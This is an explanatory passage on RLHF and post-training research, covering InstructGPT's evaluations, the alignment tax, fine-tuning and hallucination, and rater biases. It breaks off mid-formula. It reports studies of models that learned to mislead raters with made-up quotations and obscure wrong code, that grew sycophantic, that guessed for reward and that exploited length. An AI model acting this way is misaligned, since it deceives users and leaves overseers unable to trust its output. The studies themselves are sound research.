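The KL divergence that the developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it is smaller than that logarithm, the model doesn't make full use of the data. If it is larger, the extra freedom brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

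They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Both curves flatten quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would increase it by less than 3%. These tests selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the result still needs checking in full training runs.

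Both studies also leave out raters' mistakes, because they treat the gold model's judgments as correct by definition. If most real raters preferred the confident answer about harmful bacteria, more comparisons would only make the reward model more likely to score that answer higher.

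## How much did the method improve the models?

A reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better, so OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by asking people which answers they preferred. The results are from 2022, and the models were all far weaker than today's. But OpenAI tested prompting, demonstrations and comparisons separately, so the results show roughly what each one added.

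### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. For each prompt, raters graded several models' answers from 1 to 7, noted specific faults such as invented facts, and ranked the answers. The researchers calculated how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

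Plain GPT-3 did worst. A prompt with worked examples improved its answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. Training on demonstrations worked better than prompting, and adding comparisons worked best. The table shows how often raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

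| Compared with (all 175 billion parameters) | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the best prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | 73% ± 2 |

The last two intervals overlap, so these figures alone don't show that demonstrations beat a good prompt. The evidence for that comes from comparing the prompted model directly with the demonstration-trained one.

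An InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prompt. The small model was more useful to someone who simply typed in a request, but GPT-3 was still more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, GPT-3 got 79.1% right and the small model got 55.9%.

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article, raters also found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT was better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, but had trouble with several at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also sometimes accepted false premises or hedged when answering simple questions.

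The test prompts came from customers using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

### Raters who trained the model and then judged it

The contractors who produced the training data also judged the finished models. If training had fitted InstructGPT to the tastes of these 40 people, they would naturally rate it highly.

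As a check, OpenAI hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which left the models little room to do better. The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the contractors shared.

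But the second group came from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, and neither group included the customers who had written the prompts. The check makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned to please particular people, though it doesn't show whether customers would have chosen the same answers.

### A million academic examples

Instead of paying trainers to write answers, developers could use collections of academic language tasks, such as classification, question answering and translation, that researchers had already reworded as instructions. Two of these collections were FLAN, with 1.2 million examples, and T0, with 96 million.

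Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two datasets, FLAN and T0, and kept the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's demonstrations. Raters liked them more than plain GPT-3 and about as much as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but less than the model trained on demonstrations. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 percentage points.

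The likely reason is that the academic tasks differed from what customers wanted. Academics favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that academic datasets lack the variety of real requests.

The test favoured InstructGPT, whose training prompts came partly from the same kind of customers. The result is better evidence that FLAN didn't match the test than that FLAN is bad data, and later experiments reported in *Olmo 3* support this reading. AI2 added different datasets to a mix of 100,000 training examples and measured chat with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model estimates how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. Adding FLAN left the chat score at 5.8 but raised a reasoning score from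 29.5 to 35.0. Adding WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, raised the chat score to 19.2.

AI2 had seen the same pattern with Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a set of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. When the team removed WildChat from the demonstrations, the chat score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. Both projects still kept about 90,000 FLAN prompts in their final data. Ouyang and colleagues had expected the best instruction-following model to combine both kinds of data.

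### More obedient, for better or worse

InstructGPT's training made it follow instructions, including harmful ones. To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 5,000 sentence openings and used software to score the continuations. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the average toxicity scores of the largest models.

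| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic when given no such instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Raters confirmed the first two results. They rated the demonstration-trained model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

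Training had given the model better control over its tone without making it reliably polite. Ouyang and colleagues say the model's greatest limitation may be that it usually does what the user asks, even if that could cause real harm. This is to be expected, because the contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data. OpenAI was reluctant to train the model to refuse requests, partly because the harm depends on how the output is used. For example, someone might want toxic text to train a filter against it.

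The method did not reduce bias. One test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. A model that favored neither pronoun would give both sentences the same probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, roughly the entropy of a 79–21 split. On a second test, which also varies names, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413.

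Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its entropy scores to 0.696 and 0.243, and lower entropy is taken to mean more bias. But entropy measures only how certain a model is, so a model that always chose the female mechanic would score as badly as one that always chose the male. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the choices and think instructions may simply make the model more certain.

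### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for abilities that a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable models without this training. The table shows how much of the loss from reinforcement learning OpenAI recovered by mixing in pretraining text. The scores are for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

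| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions requiring reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

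The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the version without pretraining text scored 13.1, and InstructGPT scored only 15.2. The demonstration-trained model had already dropped to 15.8, so reinforcement learning can't account for most of this loss. Part of it may come from format, as with the copies of ChatGPT, because the test expects short answers and, without worked examples, the model isn't shown how brief to be.

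The repair might not last, either. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT for twice as long, its scores on the two reading tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that pretraining text could bring back some of the unwanted behaviour it contains.

### Helpful or harmless?

Anthropic trained for harmlessness from the start. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used comparisons to train for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the two qualities in separate tasks, according to another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022). They chose the more helpful of two answers in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmless answer. A model trained on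 both sets of comparisons was significantly more harmless than one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and Bai and colleagues analysed them as competing objectives. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key. A rater judging helpfulness will prefer clear instructions, while one judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal. If one reward model is trained on both kinds of judgment, its score for a refusal will depend on how much data there is of each kind and how similar the prompts are. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI foresaw the same difficulty, fearing that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests. They thought developers should be able to adjust what the model refuses for each application.

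Anthropic also updated its reward models and assistants about once a week with new comparisons, an approach that Meta later used for Llama 2. Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times as much divergence.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found that RLHF improved results on almost all its standard language tests and was compatible with training for specialised skills such as Python programming and summarisation. RLHF therefore does not inevitably cause an alignment tax, but the two companies used different models and data, so it is hard to say why their results differed.

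DeepMind split good behaviour into separate rules for its chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, and asked raters about each rule individually. Their answers showed which rule a response had broken, which an ordinary comparison does not show.

Sparrow could also search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the model wrote a search query, which the software sent to Google. The software then added a page title and an excerpt to the conversation before the model answered. The screen could show the excerpt beside the answer so that people could check the answer against it.

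### What later models repeated and revised

AI2 publishes its models' scores after each stage of post-training, so outsiders can check whether the early results still hold. The three stages are the ones already described for OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they transferred easily to OLMo 2 from Tülu 3, which has a different base model. The table shows AlpacaEval chat scores and average safety test results.

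| Model and test | After demonstrations | After comparisons | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, chat | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B, chat | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, chat | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B, safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

As with InstructGPT, training on comparisons greatly improved chat. But this time models supplied the preferences, and another model judged the chat test. If these models tend to rate the same kinds of answers highly, the scores have the same weakness as when OpenAI used the same contractors for training and testing.

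Safety scores fell after the comparison stage in these three models, which fits the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model's score rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9. Demonstrations also seem to teach refusals with little effect on other abilities. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of Tülu 3's demonstrations, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other eleven tests barely changed (57.1 with the examples, 56.5 without). Those tests mostly cover knowledge, maths and programming, so they would not measure whether the model had become too cautious with borderline requests. To prevent that, the researchers included examples contrasting requests the model should refuse with similar ones it should answer.

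The alignment tax looks different in these models. Training on comparisons raised the smallest Tülu 3's average score from 60.6 to 64.7 and its maths score from 31.5 to 42.0, though its programming score fell by a few points. Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3.1 Instruct's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9, while its chat score fell by almost 10 points. In another experiment, training an Olmo 3 model only on precise instructions, such as length limits, made its chat worse. Mixing in other kinds of task prevented this, much as mixing in pretraining text had protected InstructGPT's reading scores.

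Rewards based on program checks also helped models follow explicit constraints, one of InstructGPT's weak points. On a test of unfamiliar constraints, Olmo 3 Think 32B, which reasons before answering, scored 37.0 after training on demonstrations and 34.4 after training on comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 47.6, and a much longer run raised it to 68.1.

The biggest revision concerns what comparisons are for. Many developers had treated them mainly as a way to match people's preferences, and left them out when training models to reason. For Olmo 3 Think, AI2 used comparisons in which no one had judged the individual answers. The preferred answer simply came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Further imitation of the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but learning to prefer them to the smaller model's answers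 made it better. The average scores of a 7-billion-parameter version on ten tests show what each stage added:

| Training after demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| Comparisons | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Comparisons, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance. But AI2 also found that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered when a model did judge them. Using a better judge and better models to write the answers brought no improvement at first, probably because even the rejected answers were good. The comparisons became useful once the researchers added weak answers and rejected the worst one.

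Such gains can come with side effects that the main tests miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after the comparison stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs of answers from the larger and smaller models raised the rate more than training only on pairs that a model had judged, even though nobody had chosen the larger and smaller models' answers for being agreeable.

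## Can this data make a model truthful?

When a task supplied the text to work from, InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3. A rater can catch such inventions by checking the answer against the text. Most questions to a chatbot come without a source text. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong, and it gave three reasons this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Demonstrations misled the model, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the trainer knows.

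### The trainer's knowledge and the model's

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem with demonstrations in an April 2023 talk, published by Berkeley Talks as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, he argued that a model leaves pretraining with a large store of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it what to do with them. If a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the trainer writes "sci-fi", the model probably has that fact already, so it learns to state facts it has stored. If the question is instead about the Han Solo spin-off film, the trainer may correctly write "Solo" when the model's pretraining data never mentioned the film. Training on that correct answer still makes the model more likely to give a title confidently, so it learns to guess.

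The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the trainer hasn't heard of the film and writes "I'm not sure", or gets the title wrong, a model that could have given the title learns not to. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then give it when the user slightly reworded the question, although this may have had other causes.

Leo Gao had described the guessing problem earlier, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Even careful trainers can't avoid it, because they can't see which facts the model has learned. The right demonstration also differs between models, since an answer based on facts a large model has learned may teach a small one to guess. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often.

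### Where is Benedict?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when demonstrations contain facts that are new to the model. To find out which facts were new to their model, a base version of Google's PaLM 2, they asked it each question after ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of about 36% of the facts. For example, its answers to "Where is Benedict located?" included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

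They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size containing different kinds of fact, and tested it on questions not in the training data. The table shows accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions | Facts the model knew best |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the model sometimes got right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
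| Natural mix, 36% unknown | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| All unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. This simple formula fitted accuracy well throughout training:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

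Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact hurt the model about as much as learning to state a known one helped it. The model also got worse at kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder.

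Fifty passes over the training data is a lot, but InstructGPT went through its demonstrations sixteen times. The bigger limitation is that Gekhman and colleagues used one model and questions with very short answers. Their results still influenced practice. They note that Meta tried to keep Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Guessing or forgetting?

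Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no new facts.

But they doubt that the model was learning a habit of guessing. If it were, new facts should do the same harm whatever they were about. To test this, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning 10,000 blended names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while learning 10,000 codes lowered it by 2.1. Names that mixed the two had an effect in between. With a million invented places,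 the drop was 39 points for blended names and at most 4 for codes. A model that had learned that Bergadena is in Greece could start to get Milan wrong, apparently because its internal representations of the two names overlap.

They tested a remedy that resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. In a more realistic test with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

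This is strong evidence that much of the damage is forgetting. It is less relevant to Schulman's argument, because the model had been able to answer the test questions. He was worried about questions the model can't answer, where it should admit that it doesn't know.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested that case more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and changed only the answers to unfamiliar ones. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the model split its guesses between B and C on new unfamiliar questions, but still answered familiar ones sensibly. In a trivia test, they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often the less familiar a new question was. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels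 at random, the model used the phrase as often for questions it could answer as for those it couldn't. So demonstrations can teach a model to admit that it lacks an answer, but only if the trainer attaches those admissions to questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of guessing inside the network. They trained models on invented biographies and made every fact of one kind, such as what people had studied, new to the model. Its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people whose biographies it had already learned. It gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question, which is roughly what one would expect if it had learned to name a plausible subject for anybody. Even a few new facts did a lot of harm if the training data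 contained no familiar ones of the same kind, but adding a little familiar material late in training undid much of the harm.

If the ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, the model may be a better source of demonstrations than a well-informed person. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) supports this for longer texts. Fine-tuning on a model's own writing, filtered by the model's estimates of what was true, often led to more accurate output than fine-tuning on verified reference text.

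### Why eat socks after meditating?

Schulman recommended including demonstrations in which the assistant expresses doubt, challenges a premise or admits a mistake. These help only if the model learns when to do so. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered reasons. They suspected that few training prompts had contained false premises. They told contractors in the final evaluation that a good answer corrects a premise like this one, but instructions to raters affect a model only through the examples and rankings that result.

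Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because they had asked contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to reward hedging. InstructGPT had learned to sound uncertain, but it could still hedge when the answer was obvious and confidently answer a question with a false premise, such as why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Schulman thinks that a model has to learn when to be uncertain through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produced itself, so nobody needs to know in advance what the model knows. This is one answer to the question Goldberg (2023) raised in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* of why reinforcement learning should work better than demonstrations.

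### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − w(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", when:

p > w / (1 + w)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (w) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
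| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

If a right answer scores 1 point and declining to answer scores 0, a developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% sure can set the penalty for a wrong answer at 3 points. Without a penalty, guessing has a higher expected score than declining, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Kang and colleagues trained models with two versions of such a reward. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In one version, "I don't know" also scored −3, so a guess could never score lower, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. In the other, "I don't know" scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 60%. That model increasingly declined to answer as the questions became less familiar.

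Admitting ignorance has a cost, which Gekhman and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate. When half the training facts were unknown, their model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. When they replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, this works out as follows:

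| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The more cautious model gave about 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. It scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2. With no penalty, the model that always answers scores best.

AI tests usually don't penalize wrong answers, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Of the ten well-known benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions might still rank an honest admission of ignorance below a fair answer with some invented content. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong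 dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" on a test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance and no penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues blame both testing and pretraining for such errors. Pretraining produces them because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They claim that post-training would reduce these errors further if developers weren't trying to do well on tests that reward guessing. Training presumably rewards guessing too if a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

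"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to existing tests, such as "Answer only if you are more than 75% confident", along with a matching penalty for wrong answers. The paper gives that penalty as 2, but its own formula makes it 3. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a careful model could be best under one unstated rule and a bold model under another.

### Answers that fool the rater

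Raters can penalize a wrong answer only if they can tell it's wrong, and ordinary comparisons include no such penalty. If a user asks what causes a smell in their sourdough, and most raters prefer a confident explanation about bacteria to "I'm not sure what causes that smell", training will discourage the honest answer.

The formula shows how quickly missed errors weaken the penalty. If raters catch a share d of wrong answers and treat the rest as right, the expected score for answering becomes:

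1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + w)

With a penalty of 3, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being wrong and getting caught, (1 − p) × d, is below a quarter. If raters catch only one wrong answer in five, the model maximizes its expected score by answering every question, even those it has no chance of getting right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how many of a model's errors people catch before and after the model gets this kind of training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve hard puzzles. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. They also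 hired 10 engineering and computing students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two models. The reward model for one was based on judgements of similar arguments, and the reward model for the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

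| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after the training, but raters approved their output between 6 and 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the raters' judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The raters put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

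Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it wrongly argued that open-access publishing would bring publishers more money, and supported this with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The rater agreed, citing the statistics as a reason. Incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and often passed every test the student wrote.

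The second row shows roughly how this would affect a penalty of 3. Raters caught 53% of the wrong answers before training and 30% afterwards. If they never rejected a right answer, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score would fall from 0.53 to 0.16, when the developer had intended it to be 0.75.

These were small models on two difficult tasks, and the programming reward was only a stand-in for human judgement. The reading result with Chatbot Arena data is the most worrying, because developers train on preferences of that kind. Although nobody had rewarded the model for deceiving people, it had learned to produce what they approve of, a problem that also causes sycophancy.

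### Helping the rater

Developers could use better raters or give them more time. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently find them. But Wen and colleagues consider such judgements too expensive to collect on the scale that training needs. More time is also not enough on its own, because the first reward model in the table was based on judgements made without a time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading. The study didn't compare raters with different levels of skill.

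Search tools could help when the rater lacks the facts. Schulman wanted models to find and cite sources, much as DeepMind's Sparrow did. But someone still has to read the sources carefully, and the readers in Wen and colleagues' study were misled by selective quotations even though they had the whole passage. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards making something up.

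Models can also help raters check answers, for example by writing critiques or test cases, or by debating each other in front of the rater. Schulman thought this was becoming necessary because raters could no longer keep up with the models. Wen and colleagues consider it promising, but found that most earlier studies had not tested it on hard-to-spot errors, which are the ones that matter here.

The best evidence is for automatic checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than seeming correct, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Automatic checks require a known answer or a thorough set of tests, which developers have for programming puzzles but not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

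A reward model can estimate whether the claims in longer factual texts are true, but its own knowledge has gaps. Kang and colleagues found that its scores for unfamiliar claims tend towards the scores that unfamiliar claims received in its training data. Overestimates do more harm than underestimates because they reward the language model for inventing facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to avoid overestimating unfamiliar claims, and the resulting language models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with ordinary reward models.

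## Whose tastes and judgement does the model learn?

Better tools can help raters catch factual errors, but they won't change what raters like. Someone who checks every claim may still prefer the longer of two correct answers, or the one that takes the user's side. Tastes that vary from person to person partly cancel out in the data, but training can turn a taste that most raters share into a much stronger tendency in the model.

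### From 60% to 98%

In an invented example, a prompt has two equally accurate answers, one of which compliments the user, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the complimentary answer, the reward model should score it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The odds of a compliment under the formula for the best policy are then 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

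| β | Answers with a compliment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 it compliments nearly everyone, even though four in ten raters would rather it didn't. Best-of-n sampling can exaggerate even more, because it uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If one answer in ten contains a compliment, and a compliment adds a tiny amount to otherwise equal scores, picking the best of 16 answers produces a compliment 81% of the time.

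The reward model here correctly predicts what most raters prefer, unlike in over-optimisation. More comparisons from the same raters would only confirm its predictions.

### Copied sentences and longer answers

Raters' shortcuts, like their tastes, can shape what a model learns. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, which returned the first three sentences of the text.

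Copying did have an advantage in accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. A rater who cares about accuracy could reasonably choose the copies. But accuracy doesn't explain why raters so strongly preferred them to summaries written by people. Raters can check for copying very quickly, and the researchers concluded that raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

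Length is a more general example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. They sorted the answers into bands of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain in reward came from writing longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model it started from.

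| Comparisons from | Average tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Learned reward | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-made dialogues (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that rewarded only length worked about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The judges were simulated with OpenAI's models, which may themselves have favored longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with useful detail.

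The researchers' attempts to remove the bias toward longer answers had mixed results. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges liked the shorter answers about as much as before. On the dialogues, the same change cut the average only from 94 tokens to 82, and the new answers won just 41% of comparisons with those from the ordinary version. Subtracting points for length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

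Changing the comparisons was no more reliable. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the link between score and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding more pairs to the data roughly halved the link on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, but no remedy worked in all three settings.

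### Caution and familiar jokes

A shared taste can also come from the developer's instructions. InstructGPT probably learned to hedge partly because OpenAI asked labellers to reward humility. The same training helped on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when researchers told models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure. Ouyang and colleagues report that their trained models leaned towards true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence.

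A taste for the familiar may explain why chatbots repeat themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate this with five requests for a joke about coffee, all of which produce the one in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward for an answer y is partly its real quality and partly how typical it is:

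r(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, which serves as a measure of typicality, and α is the weight raters give it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

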